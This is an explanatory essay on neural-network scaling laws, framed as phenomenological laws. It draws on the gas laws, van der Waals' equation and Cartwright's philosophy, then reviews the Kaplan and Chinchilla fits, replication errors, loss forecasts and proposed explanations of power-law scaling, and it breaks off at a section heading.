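# Scaling laws and other regularities of trained neural networks as phenomenological laws

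## What is a phenomenological law, and what does an equation of state do?

A phenomenological law is a relation between measured large-scale quantities that people find by experiment and can use without knowing the mechanism. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, is the standard example. Boyle published it in the seventeenth century, about two hundred years before physicists agreed that gases consist of molecules.

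Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognizers, show similar regularities. The average error of a language model falls along a smooth curve as its developers make it larger. The internal activity of an image classifier settles into a fixed geometric pattern late in training, and the confidence a model assigns to its answers often matches the fraction that are correct. Theory only partly explains these regularities. Whether people can rely on them anyway, as engineers rely on the gas laws, depends on what made the gas laws reliable.

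### The gas laws and a heated can

The experimenters who worked out the gas laws wanted to understand nature, and some of them also wanted to fly balloons, as the textbook chapter UCF's *Relating Pressure, Volume, Amount, and Temperature* recounts. Boyle found that at a constant temperature the volume of a gas varies inversely with its pressure. Air that fills 15.0 milliliters at 13.0 pounds per square inch reaches 26 pounds per square inch when someone squeezes it into half the space. Around 1700 Guillaume Amontons showed that in a sealed, rigid container the pressure rises in proportion to the temperature in kelvins, a scale that starts from absolute zero at −273 °C. Jacques Charles gave his name to the matching rule for volume at constant pressure. In 1811 Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of any two gases, at the same temperature and pressure, hold equal numbers of molecules.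 Together these rules make up the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature in kelvins and n the amount of gas in moles (one mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules). R is a constant that is the same for every gas, and it equals 8.314 when pressure is in kilopascals and volume is in liters.

The ideal gas law is an equation of state, a phenomenological law that relates the few quantities that determine a material's condition. These quantities, called state variables, describe the material's present condition, regardless of how it got there.

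One of the chapter's exercises shows how little a user of such an equation needs to know. An empty hair spray can still holds some isobutane, the propellant gas, at 24 °C and 360 kilopascals. The can is left in a car that heats up to 50 °C. Because it is rigid and sealed, V and n stay the same, and so does the ratio P/T. The temperatures are 297 and 323 kelvins, so the new pressure is 360 × 323/297, or about 390 kilopascals, which can be compared with the strength of the metal to judge whether the can will burst. The can holds roughly 3 × 10²² molecules, but the calculation uses no fact about any of them and would give the same result for air.

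By Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is F = kx, where x is the extension and k is the spring's stiffness. Engineers use the law without any theory of the bonds between metal atoms. It stops holding when the spring is stretched so far that the metal rearranges, and the spring then no longer returns to its original length.

In 1857 Rudolf Clausius showed how Boyle's law follows if a gas consists of tiny points in rapid motion. By then people had been using the law for nearly two centuries, and his explanation did not change any of the pressures they had calculated with it.

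### Cartwright's argument

In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that phenomenological laws can be true of actual cases, whereas fundamental laws, such as Newton's law of gravitation or Schrödinger's equation, describe highly idealized objects that exist in models. Her view reverses a natural ranking, which places fundamental laws higher because they should hold everywhere and phenomenological laws should follow from them.

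*Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, a chapter of that book, makes the case using gravity. Under Newton's law, two bodies attract each other with a force Gmm′/r², where m and m′ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. As a description of what bodies do, this is false for any two bodies that also carry electric charge, because an electrical force acts on them as well. Between the electron and the proton in an atom, the electrical force is far stronger than gravity, so Newton's formula is not even roughly right about the actual force. Cartwright grants that the law becomes true if one adds the proviso "if no other forces are at work", but it then covers only the cases in which gravity acts alone, and physicists wanted it largely for more complicated ones. She therefore claims that there is a trade-off between truth and explanatory power, because a law that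 explains by combining with other laws has to keep its form when combined, yet it does not by itself describe what happens when they act together.

Most physicists would answer that forces add. Gravity contributes one force and electricity another, each formula correctly gives its own contribution, and the sum determines the motion. Cartwright replies that only the total force occurs and that the components are steps in a calculation. When two equal forces pull a body in opposite directions, it stays where it is, and she finds it implausible that it has in some sense moved both ways. She concedes that intuitions differ on such cases. A defender of component forces can point out that Newton's formula keeps giving the right contribution in many different combinations of forces, which would be odd if it described nothing.

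Her other reply, which does not depend on how that dispute is resolved, is that mechanics has a general rule for adding causes together but most of science does not. Cartwright reports an engineering colleague's estimate that the available methods of statistical mechanics, the theory that derives bulk properties from the behavior of molecules, could not treat 90 percent of engineering systems. Engineers instead use old phenomenological laws such as Fick's law for diffusion (1855), Fourier's law for heat flow, and Ohm's law for electric current.

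Phenomenological laws also fail when causes mix, as Cartwright acknowledges. Under Fick's law, a substance dissolved in a liquid spreads from higher to lower concentration at a rate proportional to the concentration gradient. If the liquid's temperature also varies from place to place, the temperature differences drive an additional flow, called the Soret effect, and Fick's law alone gives the wrong rate. One can add a term for the effect, but the enlarged law is specific to that situation. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than the slogan that phenomenological laws are the true ones. They can be true of real things in the conditions under which people established them, but they may fail when another cause is at work. Cartwright later told The Philosophers' Magazine that her target had been the truth of certain very abstract principles and that she did not think she had ever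 called it an attack on realism. In the essay, however, she accepts the anti-realist label while warning that it may mislead.

### Repair at the edge, and what happens at a phase transition

The ideal gas law works well at low pressures and high temperatures. OpenStax's *Non-Ideal Gas Behavior*, another textbook chapter, gives the two reasons why it fails elsewhere: molecules take up room, and they attract one another. In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals put in a correction for each:

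(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant b represents the volume that the molecules occupy, and a represents the strength of their attraction. Each gas has its own values of a and b; for example, a is 0.0342 L² atm/mol² for helium, 3.59 for carbon dioxide and 20.4 for carbon tetrachloride. When the gas is dilute, both corrections become negligible and the equation reduces to PV = nRT, which is already accurate under those conditions.

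OpenStax compares the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation for 3.46 moles of carbon dioxide in a 4.25-liter flask at 229 °C. The ideal gas law gives a pressure of 33.5 atmospheres. In the van der Waals equation, the correction for the size of the molecules raises this to 34.74, and the correction for their attraction subtracts 2.38, leaving 32.4. The ideal gas law is off by about 3 percent, which is good enough for many purposes, but it would not be good enough under stronger compression.

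Van der Waals did not regard his equation as finished. In his Nobel lecture, *The equation of state for gases and liquids* (1910), he complained that people thought he expected fixed values of a and b to match experiment, which he never had. He knew that b shrinks as the gas becomes denser, but for decades he could not find the law of that shrinkage. The discrepancy is plain at the critical point, the temperature and pressure at which the difference between a liquid and its vapor vanishes. With constant a and b, PV/RT for one mole should equal 3/8 there, or 0.375, but van der Waals took a value of 1/3.77, about 0.265, from Sydney Young's measurements. Letting b vary with volume removed some of the discrepancy. To account for the rest, he concluded that no equation of state could fit the data unless molecules gather into clusters, and he introduced a new state variable for the degree of clustering.

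Below the critical temperature, the van der Waals equation fails more drastically. Its curve for a fixed temperature has a stretch where pressure rises with volume, which happens in no stable substance. A real fluid instead separates into liquid and vapor, and the pressure stays constant while their proportions change. In 1875 James Clerk Maxwell gave a geometrical rule for finding that pressure from the curve. While both phases are present, pressure and temperature no longer determine the volume. Water at 100 °C and one atmosphere may be all liquid, all steam or any mixture of the two, so finding its volume also requires measuring the proportion of steam.

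Extrapolation across such a point can be badly wrong. As a mole of methane cools at atmospheric pressure, its volume follows Charles's straight line until it liquefies at 111 kelvins. Extending the line to 100 kelvins predicts about 8.2 liters of gas, but the methane is by then less than 0.04 liters of liquid. Nothing in the measurements above 111 kelvins indicates this drop. Hohm (2026) explains in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* that, in strict mathematics, a phase transition is a discontinuity that only an infinitely large system can have. A bucket of water contains some 10²⁵ molecules, a finite number, so its properties change smoothly even as it freezes, but so steeply that for practical purposes the change is a jump.

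### Equations of state and general laws

The second law of thermodynamics is a different kind of law because it contains no constants specific to a material, such as carbon dioxide or steel, and rules out the same things for every material. In one common wording, heat never passes by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. The law also implies that no engine running in a cycle can turn all the heat it draws from a hot source into work, whatever fluid it uses.

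But we cannot calculate the pressure in the spray can from the second law. We need an equation of state, and for an accurate result we need the constants of the particular gas. General laws do limit which equations of state are possible. Thermodynamics, for example, rules out the rising stretch of the van der Waals curve. The ideal gas law lies somewhere between a general law and an equation for a particular gas. Its one constant is universal, but it holds only for thin gases, in which the differences between gases hardly matter.

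### Five tests

An equation of state is useful because it has five properties. Each can serve as a test of any other relation claimed to have the same status.

The test of *sufficiency* is whether a few measured variables determine the outcome. Volume, temperature and amount were enough for the can of propellant, but pressure and temperature are not enough for boiling water. When the test fails, a variable is often missing, as van der Waals concluded about his clusters.

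*Path independence* means that the relation between measured quantities does not depend on the system's history. The can reaches 390 kilopascals at 50 °C whether the car warmed slowly or the can first spent a night in a freezer. An overstretched spring is not path independent, because its length under a given load depends on the heaviest load it has ever carried. Neither is very pure water, which can stay liquid well below 0 °C if it cools undisturbed. At the same temperature and pressure, one sample may be ice and another liquid, depending on how they got there.

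A law also has to save its user work, which it does when its constants transfer from one sample to another. Someone who measures a and b on one flask of carbon dioxide can use them for every other flask of the gas. The stiffness k in Hooke's law applies to only one spring, which makes it less useful, but engineers can calculate it from the spring's dimensions and an elastic constant that holds for any spring made of the same steel. If every new sample required a new fit, the formula would only summarize data that its user already had.

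Another feature of a phenomenological law is *a stated domain*, the conditions under which the law holds. For the ideal gas law, "low pressure and high temperature" is a rough statement of the domain, and the van der Waals corrections sharpen it by letting a user estimate the ideal law's error. Scientists do not always state the domain where a reader would look for it. Cartwright's *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much* describes an optics textbook that, on page 21, presents Snell's law, the rule for how light bends on entering a new medium, without any limits. Some 500 pages later, the book adds that the law holds only for media whose optical properties are the same in all directions.

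The hardest of the five is *correct prediction under intervention*. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Boyle's law, by contrast, correctly predicts how much the pressure rises when somebody pushes in the plunger. Cartwright's examples show that a relation may have held in every recorded case because some other cause stayed constant, and that an intervention may be the first thing to change that cause. For example, Fick's law fails when somebody heats one side of a liquid mixture, because the temperature is no longer uniform.

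### Neural networks in plain words

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple operations in sequence. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in those operations. A language model is a network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). Large networks have hundreds of billions of parameters and train on trillions of tokens (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*).

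Developers train a model to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, in units called nats. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and one that gave it 1 percent has a loss of 4.6. Some researchers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, the uncertainty of an even choice among seven or eight tokens. In each step of training, gradient descent calculates how the loss on a batch of text would change with every parameter, and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. The goal is generalization, which Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training &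 Generalization*, define as accurate prediction on new data from the same source, so researchers measure loss on text that they kept out of training.

Learning to predict text in this way is called pretraining. Post-training is further training that shapes how the model acts, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the developers reward some outputs over others. Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, which is the total arithmetic in training. Everything else about training is the recipe: the architecture (the arrangement of the operations), the mixture of data, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the optimizer and the schedule. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of scale. If it is an equation of state, the recipe corresponds to the material, and each recipe has its own fitted constants, just as carbon dioxide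 has its own values of a and b.

The comparison with gases is misleading in one respect, because researchers can record every parameter of a network at every step of training, whereas nobody could observe the molecules in Boyle's syringe. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of predicting a network's behavior to complexity. The rules of training are fully explicit, but the parts interact in so many ways that knowing them all is not enough to predict the whole. A phenomenological law would be useful here because it is simpler than a full description of the mechanism, which researchers can already observe.

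### The claim under examination

Researchers have derived a literal gas law for neural networks in one setting. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) studies networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by a common factor. Developers often add weight decay, a steady pull toward smaller weights, which makes the length of the list of weights settle at a stationary value. Let V be half the square of that length, p the strength of the decay, and T a temperature that depends on the learning rate and the randomness of the training steps. Then pV = RT exactly, with R equal to (d − 1)/2 for a network of d weights. The paper calls this striking because the derivation of the ideal gas law assumes particles that do not interact, while a network's weights interact strongly. But the researchers chose which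 quantities to treat as pressure and volume, so the match is weaker evidence than one between quantities defined beforehand. The law also describes only the size of the weights, which does not indicate how well the network predicts.

Simon and colleagues make a bolder comparison while arguing that a full theory of deep learning is possible. Their table of parallels between deep learning and physics lists neural scaling laws beside the laws of Kepler, Snell, Boyle, Hooke, Ohm and several others. They point out that experimenters found many of these laws before theorists could explain them, and that steam engines were running before thermodynamics existed, so there is good precedent for a young science having empirical laws it cannot yet explain. Within one family of architectures, they report, the final loss follows a power law in just three quantities: network size, amount of data and compute.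 They say nobody yet knows why, and they warn that most large-scale statistics of networks obey no simple law.

The laws in that table have different uses, however. Astronomers could use Kepler's laws to predict where a planet would be next year, but they could not move a planet to see whether the laws would still hold. An electrician can use Ohm's law to predict the current after deliberately changing the voltage, using a resistance measured beforehand, provided that the wire does not get too hot. A scaling law could be as good as Kepler's laws at forecasting the next point on a curve and still be of little help to someone who wants to change the training recipe.

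## How accurately do scaling laws predict loss?

Researchers can closely forecast a large model's loss by fitting a scaling law to much smaller models trained with the same recipe. In one public test, the error was 0.2 percent across a 300-fold gap in compute. The constants in these laws are far less certain than the forecasts, but developers have based expensive decisions on the constants.

### From Hestness to Kaplan

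In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. If loss is proportional to N^−0.1, where N is the number of parameters, every doubling of N cuts the loss by about 7 percent, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. Hestness and colleagues reported such a pattern in 2017, in a study of how models improve with more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models follows power laws over many orders of magnitude. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, give Kaplan's formula for size and data together:

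L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

D is the number of training tokens, and N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. The formula reduces to the power law (N_c/N)^α_N when data is unlimited, and to the power law (D_c/D)^α_D when model size is unlimited.

With both unlimited, the formula predicts a loss of zero. No model could reach that, because text is partly unpredictable, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out. Leaving out this minimum loss, or floor, adds little error near the fitted data but a lot far from it. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested the effect on Pythia, a public family of language models. A power law without a floor put the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model 0.50 nats too low. Adding one constant for the floor cut the average error on held-out models from 22 percent to 6 percent.

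### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, included the floor. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The Chinchilla law, named after the model that its developers then trained, predicts a loss of E + A/N^α + B/D^β for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an infinite model and infinite data. A/N^α is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, the size term halves when the model grows nearly eightfold, and the data term halves when the data grows about twelvefold.

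Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives:

- size term: 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- data term: 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
- total: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats

That is a perplexity of about 7. The floor makes up 87 percent of the loss, so according to the formula, further scaling of this recipe could lower the loss by at most about a quarter of a nat.

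Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in Hoffmann's paper, reading each model's loss from the color of its dot, and got different constants. They also found more precise versions of the published ones in comments in the paper's source file. For Chinchilla itself, the three sets of constants give these losses in nats:

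| | Hoffmann, as printed | Hoffmann, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The totals differ by less than 3 percent, but the replication has a floor 0.12 nats higher than the original's and a data term about half as large. For a smaller model, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the unrounded original and the replication both predict 2.53 nats, so no measurement at that size could distinguish them. Their predictions diverge as models grow, and the difference approaches 0.12 nats as scale increases without limit.

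Two mistakes explain most of the discrepancy. The first was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because β is an exponent on the number of training tokens, which is in the billions, the rounding raises the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The second was that Hoffmann's team averaged the fitting error over the data points instead of summing it, which made their optimizer stop before it reached the best constants. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The same mistake made the reported confidence intervals too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that intervals that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs.

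The fitted floor does not measure how unpredictable text is, although people often read it that way. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives a reason for caution in its study of networks that compress and rebuild a language model's internal activations. A large enough network could rebuild them perfectly, so the loss should have no floor, but the formula fitted much better with one.

### How to divide the compute

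Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so 1 percent more parameters adds as much compute as 1 percent more tokens. The extra parameters lower the loss by about α/100 times the size term, and the extra tokens lower it by about β/100 times the data term. A developer has split the compute well when these two reductions are equal. With the replication's constants, α times the size term and β times the data term are both 0.028 for Chinchilla, so its 20 tokens per parameter was about right. With Hoffmann's unrounded constants, the products are 0.029 and 0.041, so a smaller model with more data would have been better, at about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team instead followed its two other methods, both of which supported a ratio near 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later perturbed the original analysis in several ways and found that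 the advice still held.

Kaplan's team concluded that as compute increases, the number of parameters should grow much faster than the amount of data, but Hoffmann's team concluded that both should grow at the same rate. With 100 times the compute, that means 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), developers who followed Kaplan's advice trained several early large language models on too little data.

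Pearce and Song (2024) attributed much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers, which makes up a large share of a small model. Suppose a small model has 10 million parameters, including 5 million embedding parameters, and a large model has 1 billion, including 50 million. The large model is 100 times bigger by the full count but 190 times bigger without embeddings, so the same increase in compute seems to require a larger increase in parameters when embeddings are left out.

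Porian and colleagues (2024) closed the gap by counting the arithmetic in the last layer, shortening the warm-up (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises), and tuning the optimizer separately for each model size. All three corrections matter most for small models. A long warm-up, for example, takes up a larger share of a short run. Small errors at that end of the range had tilted the fitted line. Forecasts of loss are less sensitive to such counting choices. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable scaling law from each.

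### Forecasts made in advance

A forecast recorded before the result is known is better evidence than a good fit, because nobody can adjust the formula afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known example. OpenAI's researchers trained smaller models by the same methods, with up to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted their losses to L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the compute and c is the floor. They predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began, without using any partial results from it. They measured loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reports that the law predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and shows the result on a graph, but gives no number for the error. It also withheld GPT-4's size and compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

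Marin's *About Delphi* reports a pre-registered forecast of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, trained on about 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss. Outside researchers can repeat the forecast behind Delphi, a set of models from the Marin project, because Marin publishes its checkpoints, training recipe and data.

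Forecast accuracy can vary widely between methods, even when all the runs follow one clean recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on Delphi's seven largest runs, which include repeats with different random seeds. The Marin team's forecasts were off by 0.018 nats on average. The Chinchilla formula, fitted to 81 smaller runs of the same suite, was off by 0.149, about eight times as much. A machine-learning program that had learned the pattern in the Chinchilla formula's errors reduced the average error to 0.009.

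Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found a similar result in Hoffmann's own data. The Chinchilla formula described the whole data set well. When they fitted it only to the lower-compute runs and predicted runs with up to 50 times more compute, its accuracy fell, and it fell further as they widened the gap.

An error of 0.02 nats is only about 1 percent of the predicted loss, but it changes the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss by roughly a factor of two. With the replication's constants and a good split between model size and data, the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to compute^−0.18, so halving it takes about 50 times the compute. For Chinchilla that part is 0.157 nats, and lowering the loss by another 0.02 nats would take roughly twice the compute.

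### One curve for many training runs

The formulas so far give the loss at the end of training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a regularity in the whole course of it. They trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with about 10 to 80 million parameters on records of chess games and on small computer-generated images. Each model trained for the number of tokens that made the best use of its compute, t*. They then rescaled every loss curve:

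ℓ(x) = [L(x·t*) − L₀] / [L(t*) − L₀]

Here x is the fraction of training completed, L₀ is the estimated floor, and the rescaled loss ℓ is the loss above that floor divided by its final value. The curves for all model sizes nearly coincided. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the differences between sizes in the later part of training were smaller than the differences between repeat runs of a single model. Part of this close agreement comes from dividing by each run's own final loss, which cancels much of the random variation that persists through the run.

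The collapse follows from power laws if compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens. Suppose the loss above the floor is t^−μ + p^−ν after t tokens in a model with p parameters. At the optimal split, the data term at the end of training is the same multiple r of the size term for every model size. Dividing the loss above the floor by its final value therefore cancels p and gives ℓ(x) = (r·x^−μ + 1)/(r + 1), where x is the fraction of training completed. Curves from training with a decaying learning rate also collapse, but this sum of power laws does not fit them. Qiu and colleagues account for those curves with a separate model of the noise in the training steps.

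The rescaled loss curves no longer collapse onto a single curve when compute is split badly between model size and training tokens. In the chess experiments, the best number of tokens grew as the 1.02 power of model size. Raising that exponent to 1.2 made the final losses only slightly worse, but the rescaled curves visibly separated. A developer could treat such a separation as a warning that something in the training recipe is scaling badly, though the experiments only covered models far smaller than commercial ones.

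### Many curves through the same points

Different formulas can produce similar curves over a limited range. In the Chinchilla formula, the size and data terms are added together, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau and colleagues measured this effect directly and found that large models gain more. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding E. When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Within the range of their own 134 training runs, both formulas explained more than 99 percent of the variation in loss. On three runs well beyond that range, the average error was 5.17 percent for Chinchilla and 0.70 percent for the new formula. On another team's runs, however, the errors were almost equal, at 2.46 percent for Chinchilla and 2.31 percent for the new formula, so it is too early to say that the new formula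 is correct.

Even with the same formula, fits to the same training runs can give very different predictions. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four sets of runs from the literature, then searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well. The most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed in the compute they predicted for a given loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of the spread came from poor optimization, since the standard procedure had missed the best possible fit by between 2 and 180 percent. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1 percent of the best still differed 75-fold.

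The fitted constants also depend on which models are trained. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares designs in which model size and data rise together with designs in which they vary separately. For models trained on Wikipedia, the best-fitting A was 4.26 million with the first design and 239 with the second. When size and data always rise together, the runs give little information about which one lowered the loss, so the improvement can be attributed to either term.

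*(Mis)fitting*, a 2025 survey by Li and colleagues, found many published scaling laws hard to reproduce, and those based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer unreliable, according to a summary by Lourie and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. With 4 random choices of training settings per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need more tries because fewer settings work well for them: 7.9 percent of random choices came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. The search is still practical, since a single run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

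Even with good tuning, the laws stayed accurate over only about one order of magnitude in size. Beyond that, the forecast depends mostly on the floor, the loss at which the curve levels off. Lourie and colleagues got widely different floors from independent samples of 128 runs at each size. The floor can't be estimated until the curve starts to flatten, and the curves of small models are still steep.

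### Scaling laws and the five tests

Model size (N) and the amount of training data (D) are *sufficient* to predict loss only if other training settings follow a rule. Li and Maddison kept N and D constant and changed the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each weight update. The loss changed, but the Chinchilla formula cannot represent this because it has no variable for batch size. Li and Maddison's formula includes one and predicted the changes. Videau and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the batch size and learning rate from N and D for every run, so the loss again depended only on those two variables.

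*Path independence* fails in the middle of training. Qiu and colleagues found that each learning-rate schedule produces its own loss curve. Two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, can therefore have different losses if one has finished its schedule and the other is halfway through a longer one. For this reason, researchers compare models at the end of comparable schedules.

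Within a recipe, constants fitted to small models carry over to large ones well enough for the Delphi forecast, but they change when the recipe does. The floor depends on both the training text and the test text, according to *LLMs on the Line* (2025), and also on the tokenizer, because the loss is an average per token. A and B need a new fit too. A changed ten-thousandfold when researchers chose different models to train on Wikipedia, whereas van der Waals's constants for carbon dioxide do not change like this when an experimenter chooses a different flask. The general shape, a power law falling toward a floor, persists across many recipes, and so does the rough equality of α and β that makes size and data grow together. The best ratio of tokens to parameters still varies, and a team at DeepSeek found a lower one for better data. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, by Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues,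 proposes a way to translate a law from one body of text to another, which would save some of the refitting.

Researchers know some of the limits of the *domain* in which scaling laws hold. The Chinchilla formula fails for models trained on very little data for their size. In Hoffmann's experiments, some models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter had losses up to 70 percent higher than others with similar compute. As D approaches zero, the formula gives an infinite loss, but an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over Delphi's 128,256 tokens has a loss of only 11.8 nats. The formula also assumes that training text isn't repeated. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, reports that a model can train on the same text about four times with little harm to its performance, and that repetition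 adds nothing after about sixteen passes. It also reports that models which use only some of their parameters for each token often don't follow the usual laws.

Whether scaling laws meet the criterion of *correct prediction under intervention* depends on what the developer changes. Building a model far larger than any before it is an intervention, and the forecasts for GPT-4 and Delphi were correct. If the developer changes the recipe, the old law can't be used to predict the loss, and a new series of small models has to be trained. Lourie and colleagues did this for two arrangements of the transformer. One puts a normalization step, which keeps the activations in a standard range, before each block of operations, and the other puts it after. Putting it before was better in the range they tested. Beyond that range, the result depended on whether the two arrangements shared a loss floor. With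 separate floors, putting the step after the block eventually became better, but with a shared floor, putting it before stayed better. They recommended putting it before, partly because those models were easier to tune.

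## Why does loss fall as a power law?

Theorists have proposed at least five explanations of why loss falls as a power law, but none yet explains it as well as Clausius's moving molecules explained Boyle's law. All five produce a power law, so the shape of the curve can't be used to choose between them. They differ on the exponent, which determines how fast loss falls, and on whether it comes from the training data or from the network. In the most precise test so far, researchers calculated the exponent from two statistics of English text, and it matched the exponent measured in small models trained on two datasets.

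### The dimension of the data

A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, but most such lists look like static. Real photographs form a much smaller set, within which an image can vary in only d independent ways, where d is less than 3,072. Mathematicians call such a set a manifold and d its dimension. In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that a network divides this manifold into small regions and uses a simple approximation in each.

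Bahri, Dyer and colleagues developed the argument in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). If D training examples are scattered over the d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, or 16 times as many in four dimensions and 1,024 times in ten. When the network approximates the true function with flat pieces, its error grows as the square of the distance. A squared-error loss squares that again, so the loss should fall as D^(−4/d). The same reasoning applies to the number of parameters if each one lets the network fit another region. Bahri and colleagues call this the resolution-limited regime.

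They also describe a variance-limited regime, in which the data far outnumber the parameters. The network is almost as good as its size allows, and the remaining error depends on which examples it happened to see. The variance of an average over D random examples is proportional to 1/D, so the loss approaches its limit with an exponent of 1, whatever the data or architecture. A similar argument gives an exponent of 1 for width, the number of units in each layer, when the network is very wide and the dataset is small.

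The experiments supported the variance-limited prediction across several image datasets and architectures, with networks of about 1,000 parameters or datasets of about 100 examples. For the resolution-limited regime, Bahri and colleagues used one network to generate data for another, which let them set d, and the exponents came close to 4/d. The relationship was less clear on standard image datasets. Merging the 100 categories of one dataset into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images in another changed it strongly. The exponent therefore seemed to depend more on the images than on the classification task. It also rose with the network's width, up to a point, so the data alone did not determine it.

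The theory is harder to apply to language. If the exponent were 4/d, Chinchilla's published size exponent of 0.34 would imply about 12 dimensions, and the 0.076 that Kaplan's team measured would imply about 53. Without an independent measurement of d, the theory could fit either exponent. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) point out in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold, so it is unclear whether d even exists for language.

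### Power laws already in the data

In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) tried to derive scaling laws from a detailed model, as statistical mechanics derives the laws of thermodynamics. They first measured how much real data varies in each independent direction, ranking the directions from most to least variable. For small photographs and for Wikipedia text, the variance in the i-th direction fell roughly as i^−(1+α) over a few orders of magnitude. No cutoff separated useful directions from noise, so a larger model always had more to learn.

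Their model generates artificial data with M such directions. A fixed, random, linear transformation turns each example into N features, and training on D examples adjusts only the final layer, which combines the features into an answer. With the best penalty on large weights, the loss closely follows this formula:

L ∝ (1/N + 1/D)^α − (1/M)^α

While N and D are much smaller than M, the last term hardly matters and the loss falls as a power law, with the same exponent α as the power law in the data. Maloney and colleagues call this "power-law in, power-law out". Artificial data without the power law produced no scaling law. Because N and D enter the formula in the same way, it is best to increase them together, as Hoffmann's team recommended for language models.

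The model also limits where the scaling law applies, because the loss departs from the power law when N or D approaches M. Nobody had seen this departure in language models, and nobody knows M for natural text. The model's main weakness is that its features are random and fixed, whereas a real network learns its features during training. Maloney and colleagues suspect that this learning is not essential to scaling laws, but they cannot test that with this model.

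### Many small jumps

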